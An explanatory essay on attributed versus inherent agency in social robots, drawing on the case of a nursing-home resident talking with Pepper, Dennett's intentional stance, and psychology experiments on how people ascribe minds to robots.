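# Attributed and inherent agency in social robots: can we tell whether a machine is actually agentive?

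## What is the difference between attributed and inherent agency?

Agency is the capacity to act, which, on most accounts, means steering what happens towards a goal. Attributed agency is agency that an observer ascribes to something by word, belief or conduct, whether or not the thing has it. Inherent agency is agency that a thing has in itself, whatever anyone ascribes to it. People have agency and, on most views, many animals do too, but philosophers, anthropologists and engineers disagree about whether any machine does. The question arises in everyday life with social robots, which interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or touch, because people often talk to them as though they had likes and intentions.

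### Eriko and Pepper

The case behind these terms comes from a nursing home in downtown Tokyo, where Anne Aronsson did fieldwork in April 2019. Aronsson and Holm (2020), in *Conceptualizing Robotic Agency*, describe a resident named Eriko, aged 75 and mentally sharp, who sat in the entertainment room and talked with a robot for about ten minutes about what she had eaten and what she planned to do that afternoon. She held its gaze, gestured as she might with a person, and told it that it made her happy. One caregiver, who found such scenes disconcerting, said the robot was "just a puppet."

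The robot was a Pepper, a humanoid model about 120 centimetres tall that went on sale in 2014. It has a white plastic torso on a wheeled base, a childlike voice, a touchscreen on its chest, and cameras in its eyes and mouth that supply data for estimating people's emotions.

Aronsson asked Eriko whether she felt that Pepper was alive. She said she knew it was not, though it seemed more than a doll. After a long silence, she added that in some way it "feels alive", because it kept up a conversation with her, answered her questions and looked into her eyes. When Aronsson asked how Pepper made her feel, she said, "I really like Pepper, and I hope he likes me back!" She would miss the robot if it broke down or someone removed it from the home.

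This is one interview with one resident, in a home whose staff had coaxed reluctant residents into joining activities with the robot, so it is weak evidence about how people in general regard robots. It is useful because a few sentences of ordinary talk contain several things that scholars have called agency, and Aronsson and Holm use it to distinguish three of them.

Linguistic agency is the weakest kind. It arises whenever a sentence makes something the doer of a verb, as in "this essay argues", where the writer may mean only that the authors argue. When Aronsson asked how Pepper made Eriko feel, the question made Pepper the doer, acting on Eriko's emotions. Japanese grammar would have let both speakers omit the subject, but neither did, and Eriko twice called Pepper *kare*, "him". Aronsson and Holm concede that the wording of the question could have made Eriko more likely to attribute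 agency in her answers, so some of what she said may reflect Aronsson's phrasing.

Attributed agency goes beyond grammar. In hoping that Pepper likes her back, Eriko treats it as something capable of liking. According to Aronsson and Holm, Pepper has agency for Eriko because she believes that it does, whether or not a neutral observer would agree. Anthropologists encounter the same kind of attribution in stories of ghosts and spirits, which they commonly report at face value. But Eriko's words are rather weak evidence of belief, since she had just said that she knew Pepper was not alive, and people can hope for things they do not believe possible. It is safer to say that she attributed agency to Pepper in how she spoke and behaved, and to leave open what she believed.

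Aronsson and Holm start their account of inherent agency from the anthropologist Eduardo Kohn. Kohn holds that only living things are selves, but the conditions they draw from his work do not mention life. An inherent agent must be able to learn from the past so as to change its future behaviour intentionally. It must also relate to that past as its own, which they say is different from merely learning from it. It can do this because it has built its own version of reality through observations and mistakes, and it acts on that version. A heating system that adjusts its schedule after a week of temperature readings learns from the past in a thin sense, but it doesn't need to treat the readings as its own history to do so. Someone who remembers having been rude yesterday and resolves to be kinder today learns from the past and also relates to it as their own.

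A second case shows that agency can be attributed without language. Farmers in Takikawa, on the island of Hokkaido, bought a large robotic wolf to frighten off bears. If the plan worked as intended, a bear that saw the device took it for a dangerous animal and kept away. On Aronsson and Holm's account, the bear has inherent agency, and might in time work out that the wolf is harmless and ignore it. The wolf has only the agency that the bear attributes to it. Bear sightings did stop, although Aronsson and Holm admit that this could have had nothing to do with what any bear took the device to be.

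### Two claims that pull against each other

Aronsson and Holm claim that nobody can be sure where inherent agency is present, because nobody can enter another mind. An animal that seems to change its behaviour on purpose may only be reacting to physical stimuli, and a robot may only be following its programming. They suggest that the ability to attribute agency to others is a sign of inherent agency, but they grant that observation supports only educated guesses. They also predict that, as machine learning improves, robots will interact with people so insightfully that "the dichotomy between attributed and inherent nonhuman agency will become meaningless."

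The prediction that the distinction will lose its meaning fits badly with the conditions for inherent agency. If inherent agency consists in intentionally changing one's behaviour in the light of a past that one relates to as one's own, then a robot meets that description fully, partly or not at all, however fluently it converses. Greater fluency could make the difference harder to detect, but it could not make it meaningless. Aronsson and Holm's own wording depends on this. They write that a longer and more critical conversation might destroy Eriko's "illusion" of another self, once it became clear that Pepper reacts only in preprogrammed ways and cannot anticipate what comes next, and an illusion requires something to be mistaken about. At the end of the paper they also leave open whether a learning machine would develop a self or only something that looks like one from outside, a question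 that makes sense only if the distinction still holds.

The prediction could also have a milder meaning, either that the distinction will stop being usable because no evidence will separate the two cases, or that people will stop caring about it. Later robots may also actually meet the conditions. Aronsson and Holm say that machine learning "comes very close" to their definition, since such a program improves through observations and mistakes instead of relying on fixed instructions, though they add that at present it does so only within a very limited domain. But if robots did meet the conditions, the distinction would keep its meaning, and people who attributed agency to them would be right.

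Aronsson and Holm prefer to speak of a "processual" agency, which they locate in the exchange between person and robot. They borrow Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel's idea of an affective loop, in which the robot's expressive behaviour prompts a response from the person, which triggers more behaviour from the robot, and the person gradually becomes more involved. This describes well what happened between Eriko and Pepper and does not require Pepper to have emotions, but it does not establish whether Pepper was pursuing anything.

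### Acting, behaving and the three stances

Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "agent" more or less broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry notes a very broad sense in which anything that brings about a change is an agent. Philosophers usually reserve the word for things that perform intentional actions. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about the word, observes that AI researchers often describe systems as agents without presupposing subjectivity or any robust moral responsibility. Aronsson and Holm set that usage aside, and a manufacturer calling its product an agent is not evidence that the product is actually agentive.

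Nearly all the narrower uses of "agency" contrast acting with merely behaving. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma notes that people and dogs perform acts, while a tree's growth of leaves does not result from any act by the tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action describes several levels, from involuntary behaviour, through goal-directed activity such as a spider's and intentional action, to the autonomous action of self-conscious agents. A robot that topples over when pushed merely behaves, whereas one that turns its head to keep a speaker in view does something that at least looks goal-directed, and theories differ on how much more it would need to count as an agent. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) treats agency as a profile with several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy and long-term planning,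 so a system might rate highly on one and poorly on another.

The usual vocabulary for attributed agency comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagines someone playing against a chess computer and asks how that person could predict its next move.

A player taking the physical stance would predict the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the input energies through the circuits. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. People use the physical stance mostly for breakdowns, for example to predict that a computer will not respond because it is not plugged in.

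From the design stance, the player would predict the computer's reply from what its parts, including its program, are designed to do, assuming that each part works. Anyone who knew the program could work out the reply by following its instructions, without knowing what the computer is made of. The prediction fails if the machine malfunctions.

From the intentional stance, the player treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The player assumes that it has goals (checkmate, winning pieces), constraints (the rules and the starting position) and information (where the pieces stand and perhaps the player's known weakness for exchanging knights for bishops). The player then works out the most rational move given all this and expects the computer to make it. The method is precarious because the program may have flaws and the player may not be good enough to find the best move.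 Dennett still thought it was the only manageable way to predict the best chess computers of 1971, which had become too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance.

Dennett's definition requires only that someone can explain and predict a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He explicitly does not claim that the system really has them, and the predictions come out the same if one prefers to speak of an information store and goal specifications. A person can also switch stances towards a computer, taking the intentional stance when playing against it and the physical stance when repairing it. Taking the intentional stance towards a robot therefore means attributing agency to it, while leaving open whether it has any. Sometimes the attribution adds nothing to the ordinary mechanical account. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance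 Toward Robots*, give the example of a thermostat, whose behaviour one can predict by supposing that it wants the room at 73 degrees and knows that the temperature has fallen.

The stances also make Eriko's remarks less puzzling. In *Social robots and the intentional stance*, Veit and Browning (2023) use the design and intentional stances together to explain why people treat social robots as designed artefacts yet interact with them as if they were real agents. Eriko worried that Pepper might break down, not that it might fall ill or die, yet she expected it to answer her and look at her. She can do both without contradiction, just as a person can play chess against a machine and then call someone to mend it. Her hope that Pepper likes her fits less neatly, because the intentional stance is a method for predicting behaviour and this hope does not predict anything Pepper will do.

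### Agency, consciousness, moral agency and moral status

That hope concerns more than agency, because on some views liking someone involves feeling something. Agency, consciousness, moral agency and moral status therefore need separate definitions. Agency is the capacity to act. Consciousness in these debates means phenomenal consciousness. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, uses that definition and describes a moral agent, roughly, as an entity that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so it can be wronged.

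Toddlers act but lack moral concepts, as Semler notes, so they are agents but not moral agents, yet nobody doubts that they have moral status. People also do small things every day without being conscious of them, as when a driver presses the brake without noticing. Corporations are a more disputed case. Several theories count them as moral agents although no corporation is conscious as a group, but someone who thinks agency depends on consciousness can reply that a corporation's agency depends on the consciousness of its members. For the opposite case, the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground that have sensations, beliefs and desires and take a deep interest in the weather, but cannot behave in any way. They are conscious but not agents, unless thinking counts as acting, and it would presumably still be wrong to torment them.

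Philosophers disagree about how far the separation can go. Semler argues that a robot could in principle be a moral agent without being conscious, because neither action nor the grasp of moral reasons requires felt experience. Among those who disagree, Semler cites Himma, who holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, and Carissa Véliz, who describes algorithms as "moral zombies" that lack autonomy because they are not sentient. Whether agency alone could give something some moral status is also unsettled, and Dung raises it only as a question that a better account of agency might clarify. Agency in the basic sense may be the easiest of the four to investigate. Dennett thought it much easier to decide whether a machine can be an intentional system than whether it can be conscious or morally responsible.

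Once these notions are separated, the interview looks less decisive. Aronsson asked whether Pepper was *alive*, which is a fifth question. Bacteria are alive and corporations are not, but we can't tell from this which of them can act. Eriko said that she knew Pepper was not alive, but she did not deny that it pursues goals, and nobody asked her whether it does.

### What people ascribe, what the machine has, and how anyone could know

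Thellman and Ziemke distinguish four questions: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, what kinds of mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing those states helps people predict what a robot will do. They found studies that confused these questions, including one that described the intentional stance as resting on a decision about whether the observed agent is capable of having intentions. Viewers of a Donald Duck cartoon take this stance without making such a decision. They explain the chase by saying that Donald is angry about his stolen popcorn, even though they know he has no mental states.

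Only the question of whether robots have minds is about robots. The others are about people, and an answer to one of them need not answer another. In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, Datteri (2025) infers from Dennett's position that two people who attribute the same mental states to a robot would make the same predictions about it, even if they disagreed about whether those states exist. How well people predict a robot's behavior would therefore not show which of them believed it had a mind.

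Whether people ascribe agency to a machine is a different question from whether the machine has it. How anyone could find out whether it has agency is a third question, and the answer depends on an account of agency, since an investigator has to know what to look for. There may be no way to find out, even though the machine either has agency or lacks it. Aronsson and Holm do not consider this possibility when they argue that because we can never be sure, the distinction will become meaningless. Their argument needs the extra premise that a thing's agency consists only of what observers can detect or find it useful to ascribe. Dennett's definition comes close to supplying this premise, because it makes a thing an intentional system only in relation to somebody who is trying to explain and predict its behaviour. But Aronsson and Holm's own conditions for inherent agency do not mention an observer.

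## Why do people treat robots as agents, and do they believe it?

Long before anyone sold a social robot, psychologists found that people attribute agency to mindless things. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a rectangle, part of which opened and shut like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film in almost entirely geometrical terms. Nearly all the others wrote about living beings, usually people, who chased one another and fought.

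Movement alone can therefore prompt people to attribute agency, even without a face or a body. But Heider and Simmel did not establish that the students believed what they wrote. A story about a bully and two victims is much shorter than a geometric description of the film, and someone can tell it while knowing that triangles have no desires. Later experimenters used robots, and most of their results also leave it unclear whether participants believed the agency they described was real.

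### What makes people attribute agency to a robot

Many psychologists think people attribute agency to robots by default. Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed in 2007 that people apply their knowledge of human beings to whatever seems to act, because they know far more about humans than about anything else. People may then scale back this attribution, depending on what else they know about the thing, how much they need to deal with it successfully, and whether they lack company.

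Baker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, point to evidence that people sometimes start by distinguishing robots from people. In one series of experiments, Daniel Levin and colleagues asked participants to predict what a person, a computer and a robot would do after each had picked one of two objects on a table and the objects had swapped places. Anyone who thinks the agent wanted the object it picked should expect it to pick the same object in its new position. Participants distinguished sharply between the person and both machines, and giving the robot a human shape or a humanlike reach did not reduce the difference. They credited the robot with more goal-directedness only after the experimenters had them watch closely while it made a series of choices. In a related study, the people who answered fastest made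 the sharpest distinction.

Baker and colleagues then ran two online experiments in which people wrote arguments for or against belief in God and watched a video of a robot whose intentions were ambiguous. Those who reported more cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas, attributed more mind to the robot. This correlation could run either way, since being torn about a robot might itself produce the discomfort. Even so, some people first see a robot as a machine and attribute more mind to it when they think about it, so treating a robot as an agent is not always a reflex that thought corrects.

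Experimenters have used Dennett's intentional stance to measure people's tendency to treat robots as agents. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) built the InStance questionnaire around iCub, a childlike humanoid research robot. The questionnaire has 34 picture stories, each with three photographs in which iCub grasps, points, looks at something or moves its head. Each story comes with a mechanical explanation, which mentions something like calibration or a malfunction, and a mental one, which cites a state such as curiosity or a desire. Participants moved a slider from the middle towards the explanation they found more plausible. Scores ranged from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental).

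The 106 Italian speakers who answered online had a mean score of 40.73, somewhat towards the mechanical end of the scale. Averages for individual stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, and nine of the 34 were above 50. Of the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 62 favoured mechanical explanations overall and 27 favoured mental ones. Their answers to individual stories also tended to cluster near the ends of the scale. The mean therefore reflects a mixture of mostly mechanical and some mental answers, rather than a common view that iCub partly has a mind.

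Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance towards a robot, partly because the mean differed significantly from 0. This is weak evidence, since any answer away from the mechanical end of the scale raises the mean above 0. The variation between stories is better evidence. The robot was the same throughout, so something about the situations or the wording made people explain it differently. The evidence is mixed on whether a robot seems more like it has a mind when people are present. The published scores average about 54 for the eleven stories with one person and about 35 for the 21 with nobody, but the only two stories with two people scored low, and a statistical analysis found no common factor linked to the number of people.

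The questionnaire's wording is a weakness. Before the study, 14 people with philosophy degrees rated the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), without knowing that they described a robot. They gave the supposedly mechanical sentences an average of 4.3, and the researchers had to rewrite 15 of the 35 draft pairs. There is also no human score to compare with iCub's. When the researchers tried a version with a person in the photographs, participants found the task very strange, because people don't ordinarily explain a person's movements by the calibration of motors.

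Photographs cannot show what happens when people meet the robot. In later experiments in Italy, people answered half of the InStance items, sat beside iCub to watch three short documentary clips, and then answered the other half. Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues repeated the experiments in Singapore with another iCub (*Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, 2024).

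For one group in each country, the robot behaved in a humanlike way. It greeted participants, asked their names, made eye contact and reacted to the clips with sadness, awe or happiness, in a voice that an actor had recorded. An experimenter triggered the greetings from a distance, a method that researchers call Wizard of Oz. For the other group, iCub made repetitive movements, beeped at the clips, talked about calibrating itself and never made eye contact. The mean scores were:

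| Country | iCub's behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | humanlike | 41.72 | 54.08 |
| Italy | machine-like | 43.41 | 44.97 |
| Singapore | humanlike | 42.77 | 48.62 |
| Singapore | machine-like | 43.89 | 43.01 |

Scores rose after the humanlike session and barely changed after the machine-like one. Marchesi and colleagues found no significant effect of nationality and conclude that the result generalises across the two countries. Scores did rise in both, but the size of the effect is less certain. The rise in Singapore was about half the rise in Italy and left the average just below the midpoint, and the researchers excluded 20 of the 72 people in the Singaporean humanlike group after technical failures. The humanlike session also combined a greeting, eye contact, a human voice and displays of emotion, so we can't tell from these scores which of them caused the rise.

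Human-like looks and sociability usually go together in robots, but *Beyond human-likeness* (Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024) compared two robots in which they did not. In the study, 42 men played rock-paper-scissors in a brain scanner against four opponents: a woman, a humanoid robot with a head, torso and arms, a "mechanoid" robot with a forklift and expressive eyes but no other human features, and a computer. Participants saw a video of their opponent before and after each series of three games, but the display during play was the same for all four. The researchers had prerecorded the videos and fixed the wins and losses, but only six of the men questioned whether the videos were live. The researchers measured activity in the mentalizing network, a group of brain regions that respond when people think about what others are thinking.

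Jastrzab and colleagues preregistered the prediction that brain activity would increase from the computer to the mechanoid, then the humanoid, then the human. Several regions followed that trend, largely because activity for the human opponent differed from activity for the other three. The men's ratings suggested a different order for the robots, since they found the mechanoid more fun and more competitive than the humanoid. When the mechanoid lost, it pouted and slammed its forklift on the table, whereas the humanoid lowered its arms and shook its head. Swapping the two robots in the ranking made the trend in brain activity somewhat stronger, and the researchers suggest that how social a robot seems may matter at least as much as how human it looks.

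They acknowledge that this suggestion still needs its own experiment. They tried the new order after the ratings had pointed to it, and the two robots did not differ significantly from each other in the mentalizing regions. Activity there stayed close to its resting level, or slightly below it, against nearly every opponent. Greater activity in these regions also wouldn't establish that people attribute a mind to their opponent. A region that helps people think about minds could become more active just because someone is enjoying a contest.

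*Selfhood-attribution in a social context* (Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments with robots that did not look human. In each experiment, 80 people in Britain watched videos of small wheeled robots moving among cardboard cubes. Each experiment compared a robot that showed social behaviour with a control robot that did not. In the first, the social robot turned towards another robot as if paying attention to it, while the control robot only drove around it. In the second, the social robot turned to face whatever the other robot seemed to be looking at. In the third, it helped by moving a cube that was in the other robot's way, while the control robot moved a cube that made no difference. Participants then rated both robots on a long list of qualities.

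People who saw one sign of a self tended to infer others. They rated the helpful robot higher for sharing attention and for equifinality, the ability to reach the same goal in different ways, although the experimenters meant to vary only whether the robot helped. Pohl and colleagues think that a single cue can activate a person's whole concept of a self. The questionnaire may also have contributed to these ratings, because participants had to rate both robots on every scale and could only guess when the videos gave no relevant information.

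Ratings of agency, which covered capacities for thinking and doing rather than feeling, were an exception. The helpful robot scored higher than its control, but the robots that noticed others or shared attention did not. For the robot that noticed others, the data were about 19 times as likely if its behaviour made no difference to perceived agency as if it did. In the same team's earlier experiments, which showed a robot alone, cues such as efficiency and learning had consistently raised agency ratings.

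Pohl and colleagues suspect a trade-off between being sociable and pursuing one's own goals. The social robot in their first experiment interrupted its journey to turn towards another robot, which may have made it look less intent on reaching its destination. If so, making a robot more sociable will not always make it look more like an agent. It is hard to draw other conclusions from this experiment, because Pohl and colleagues report in their results that the control robot scored higher on most of the other selfhood scales, but in their discussion that the social robot did.

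*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies. People attribute mental states more readily to robots than to computers, and more readily still to other people, though socially interactive behaviour seems to affect this pattern. Attribution also depends on the person's age and motivation, and on the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity. The review found conflicting results between different kinds of evidence, including between people's own reports and their non-verbal behaviour or brain activity. Researchers who want to know what people believe therefore have to decide which kind of evidence to trust.

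### Belief or make-believe?

People can respond to a robot socially without believing anything in particular about it. In another part of the Singapore replication, Marchesi and colleagues had people identify a letter that appeared on one of two screens while iCub, sitting between the screens, looked towards one of them. iCub looked at the correct screen only half the time, so its gaze didn't help predict where the letter would appear. People still answered faster when it looked at the correct screen, by about 14 milliseconds in Italy and 17 in Singapore if it had made eye contact first. They followed its gaze much as they might follow a person's, but such a small difference in response time doesn't show that they believed iCub was looking for anything.

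People can treat a robot as an agent for minutes or months at a time while knowing that it is a machine. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that this is possible because people see the robot as a depiction of an agent, as they do a puppet, a ventriloquist's dummy or a character in a play.

They use Michelangelo's *David* to explain what a depiction is. A visitor in Florence can truly say that it is marble from Carrara, that it is a statue, or that it is David preparing to fight Goliath. The first remark is about the raw object, the second about the object as a depiction, and the third about the scene that viewers imagine with its help. People can talk about Asimo, a humanoid robot made by Honda, in the same three ways. It came from a factory in Japan, it looks rather like an adult, and he likes to kick footballs. Unlike the characters in a statue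 or a play, a robot's character shares the viewer's place and time, so people can join in instead of only watching. On this reading, Eriko was thinking of the character when she hoped that Pepper liked her, and of the machine when she worried that it might break down.

Clark and Fischer give the example of a robot called Smooth, which offered water to three Danish adults. The woman in the group took a glass. When the robot said "Cheers!" she raised the glass slightly and said the same, although Smooth had no arms and could not drink. She then tilted her head towards her companions and spoke to them in Danish, a language the robot had not used, which would have been rude in front of an English-speaking guest. The two men never spoke to the robot. Such differences would be hard to explain if people responded to machines socially by reflex, as some researchers have proposed. The share of people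 who return a robot's greeting also varies, from 97% of the children in one study to 78% of visitors to a concert hall and 40% of people greeted by a robotic wheelchair in a laboratory.

People's answers to direct questions about robots can seem inconsistent. Peter Kahn and colleagues interviewed 90 children and teenagers aged 9 to 15 after each had spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Sixty per cent said that Robovie had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell it. Asked whether it was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% would not commit to either answer. One child said, "He's like, he's half living, half not." Clark and Fischer think that the name "Robovie" was ambiguous, so the children thought of the character when asked about feelings and of the machine when asked about selling. That would explain the answers, but they could also mean simply that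 many of the children were unsure what Robovie was.

Strong emotion toward a robot does not show that people have forgotten it is a machine. In one experiment, about a fifth of 150 women cried at a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*. They were sad for the character whose daughter had died, though they presumably knew that they were watching actresses. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, wrote in an online forum that they loved it as one of the family, yet three quarters of their posts contained words such as "battery", "computer" or "toy".

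Clark and Fischer add that people usually recognise that someone behind a depiction, such as a puppeteer or a playwright, is responsible for what the character does. With a robot, this person is harder to identify because the controls are out of sight. People sometimes suspect that a hidden operator is working the robot, and in experiments they are often right.

Eng, Yam and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, think this account works in theory but fails when people meet a robot face to face. They compare it to a haunted house, where visitors know the werewolf is an actor, but knowing this helps them little when it chases them down a dark corridor. In one experiment, people had to switch off a robotic cat after hearing that this would wipe its memory and personality. The cat pleaded with them, and some argued back or apologised to it. In other experiments,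 people went along with a robot that misjudged the length of a line, and were more spiteful towards a robot supervisor that had criticised them if it looked more human. Eng and colleagues argue that people have no reason to retaliate against a depiction.

The critics' examples show that people can react powerfully, which Clark and Fischer accept. The werewolf is an awkward case for the critics because visitors scream at it but, as Eng and colleagues themselves say, would laugh if asked whether it was real. Clark and Fischer would explain the robotic cat much as they explain film audiences who weep. They would say that people engage with the character while still appreciating, in the background, how the depiction works, and that someone who apologises to the cat is playing a part in a scene the cat helps to create.

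People even talk to characters who cannot hear them. In Hitchcock's *Marnie*, the title character, a thief, tucks her shoes into her coat pockets and creeps out of an office. In a commentary on Clark and Fischer's article, Richard Gerrig describes a viewer who twice told her that a shoe was going to fall out. Gerrig doubts that "pretending" is the right word. He thinks the viewer was really behaving, in the moment, as if Marnie could use the advice, although a little reflection would have stopped them.

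Another commentary, by Frank Förster, Frank Broz and Mark Neerincx, describes a man who had to teach the names of objects to a childlike robot called Deechee. He thought one-word utterances would best suit its learning program, and he used little else for several sessions. But when the robot said "done" at the wrong moment, he scolded it as one might a small child. Förster and his co-authors take this as evidence that the pull of a conversation can override a person's settled view. It is hard to call the scolding a performance, because he had chosen to treat Deechee as a machine, or to call it a sign of belief, because by their account he thought he was training an algorithm. Some of what people do with robots may be neither pretence nor belief, but closer to an involuntary reaction, like flinching at a film.

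### Why it is hard to find out what people think

Friedman and Tasimi (2023), in *The second-order problem of other minds*, doubt that the evidence can show which side is right. The ordinary problem of other minds is how we can know that others have minds. Their second-order problem is how we can tell whether other people think they are dealing with a real agent or a depiction of one.

With most depictions, people show that they know the thing isn't real by holding back. Children who pretend to eat plastic fruit don't bite it, and filmgoers don't try to rescue the heroine. People hold back with robots too, but they might do so because they take the robot for a real agent of a limited kind. Buying and selling robots and holding their owners liable for damage doesn't show that people see robots as depictions. People treat dogs the same way, and slaveholding societies treated human beings this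 way, though it is unlikely that anyone took a dog or an enslaved person for a depiction. Some people chat with robots while others only give them orders, but this doesn't settle the question either, because dog owners differ in the same way.

Some of Clark and Fischer's evidence is harder to match with pets, such as owners' comments about changing Aibo's battery. But these comments only show that people know Aibo is a machine. Someone who thought it was a real agent made of plastic and circuits would mention its battery too. To support the depiction account, an experimenter would have to show that people think the agent is imaginary.

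Friedman and Tasimi think it may be easier to confirm that people believe a robot is a real agent than that they see it as a depiction of one. If people worry about a robot's welfare for its own sake, rather than because it is expensive or because cruelty to it might encourage cruelty to people, they probably believe it is a real agent. People without this concern might still believe the robot is a real agent, but one that matters very little.

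This test suits what Friedman and Tasimi mean by a genuine social agent, something that is conscious, feels things and understands what it hears, but it suits agency in the basic sense of acting towards goals less well. A person could be sure that a robot vacuum cleaner is trying to reach its charging station and feel no concern for it. Someone kicking a football with Asimo could believe that the robot is aiming at them and only pretend that it is having fun. People may well believe in one part of a robot's mind and pretend about another, though participants in the debate over depiction mostly treat that mind as a package that people either believe in or make believe.

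There are also possibilities besides belief and pretence. Datteri's *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (2025) sets out several views that ordinary people might hold about a robot's mental states, adapted from the philosophical debate over whether the unobservable things scientists describe really exist. Suppose several people say Pepper wants to talk to them. A realist thinks Pepper really has this desire. A reductionist agrees, but thinks the desire is just a state of the machinery. An eliminativist thinks there is no such desire and that a proper description of Pepper would leave it out. A fictionalist talks about Pepper's desire the way people talk about Sherlock Holmes's pipe, and an agnostic has no opinion on whether it exists. Instrumentalism is the view that such talk is useful for predicting what Pepper will do. Datteri treats it separately because it concerns what the talk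 is for and leaves open whether the desire exists.

In these terms, Clark and Fischer hold that most people are fictionalists about robots, while Friedman and Tasimi think many could be realists who believe robots have rather limited minds. An InStance score does not distinguish these views. A realist and a fictionalist could both move the slider to the mental end, because participants judge only which explanation is the more plausible description of the story. A reductionist might hesitate over every item, because they would consider both descriptions correct. Marchesi and colleagues themselves allow that people may only treat robots as if the robots had mental states.

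Datteri argued in a further paper in 2026 that questionnaires measure only part of the intentional stance. This could be true of InStance, because Dennett's stance is a method of prediction, and people filling in the questionnaire predict nothing. They see the whole story and choose between two prewritten explanations. Someone could prefer the mental explanation because it makes a better story, without any idea of what iCub would do next. Someone else could choose the mechanical explanation on principle and still, in a room with iCub, expect it to reach for the cup it was looking at. Levin's two-object task is closer to what Dennett had in mind, because participants have to make a prediction. In that task, they were at first reluctant to treat the robot as having a goal.

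### Why attributions are not evidence about the robot

Even a perfect measure of attribution would measure only people's impressions, and the experimenters changed those while barely changing the robot's own capacities. In both versions of the film-watching experiment, iCub played recorded or scripted speech and made programmed movements. The humanlike version also used a face detector to make eye contact, and a person triggered its greetings. It is implausible that these additions gave iCub new goals, yet the average score in Italy rose by 12 points. Pohl and colleagues steered their helpful robot by remote control, so any intention to help was the operator's. The robots in the study by Jastrzab and colleagues were not actually playing, since the men in the scanner saw only recordings of them.

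This doesn't mean that people are always wrong when they treat a robot as an agent. The experimenters chose simple or scripted machines because these are easy to control, and a robot that pursued its own goals might give people the same cues. People also rely on movement, gaze and helpfulness when they attribute agency to one another, and those attributions are generally right.

Even if the depiction account is right, robots could still be agents. Clark and Fischer's list of depictions includes an actress who plays Snow White at Disneyland, and she is both an agent and a depiction of one. They also point out that a depicted character can do real things. When Asimo kicks a ball to someone, the ball really travels across the floor. Whether anything in Asimo was aiming the ball depends on how the robot controls its leg, not on whether the person waiting for it is pretending, convinced or undecided.

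People's attributions could still be indirect evidence of agency in machines if people were good at detecting it. But to check how good they are, researchers would need some other way of establishing which machines have agency.

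## What would a machine need in order to have agency of its own?

To check whether people are right to see agency in a machine, we have to know what would make a machine an agent. Wong (2025) points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* that philosophers usually take it for granted that a person can act, and ask which of the person's movements are actions. But it is uncertain whether a robot can act at all.

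Wong also observes that most theories start from a favourite example of an agent and generalise from how it works. A philosopher who starts from an adult explaining her reasons will probably emphasise beliefs and desires, and one who starts from a bacterium will probably emphasise staying alive. Wong objects that this favours familiar designs, when a machine might act through some organisation that no animal has.

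Three machines can serve as examples. The first is a thermostat, which turns on the heating when a room gets too cold. The second is Pepper, the robot Eriko talked to in Tokyo, which we assume runs only fixed scripts. The third is an imaginary wheeled robot in the same nursing home. It starts by moving at random, receives a numerical reward whenever it brings a resident a glass of water, and gradually learns to go to the kitchen first.

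### Acting on beliefs and desires

The standard theory of action goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Anscombe and Davidson both held that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still her action because it is the same event as turning on the light, which she did intentionally.

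For Anscombe, a person acts intentionally if she can answer the question "Why?" about her action from her own point of view. A typical answer includes a goal and a way of reaching it. For example, she might say she is turning on a light because she wants to read and thinks she will be able to with the light on.

Davidson added that the desire and the belief must cause the movement, because people can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A man may want exercise and know that walking to work would provide it, yet walk only because his car has broken down. Davidson argued that the two reasons differ in that only the one he acted on caused him to walk.

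The machine's internal states must also cause its movement in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope. The thought of loosening his grip unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they would have justified, but he did not let go on purpose. Similarly, a robot could use so much power working out how to put down a cup that its gripper failed. The cup might land where the robot had planned to put it, but the robot would only have dropped it. The encyclopedia calls these deviant causal chains the most serious problem for the theory. Its defenders have to specify the right causal routes without simply defining them as the ones that lead to actions.

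For machines, the more important problem is that the theory may be too demanding. The spider in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action seems to be doing something, but it has no language, and Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. Defenders of the theory can reply that they are describing intentional agency and that simpler kinds exist. This reply is reasonable, but it means a machine without beliefs or desires might still be an agent of a simpler kind.

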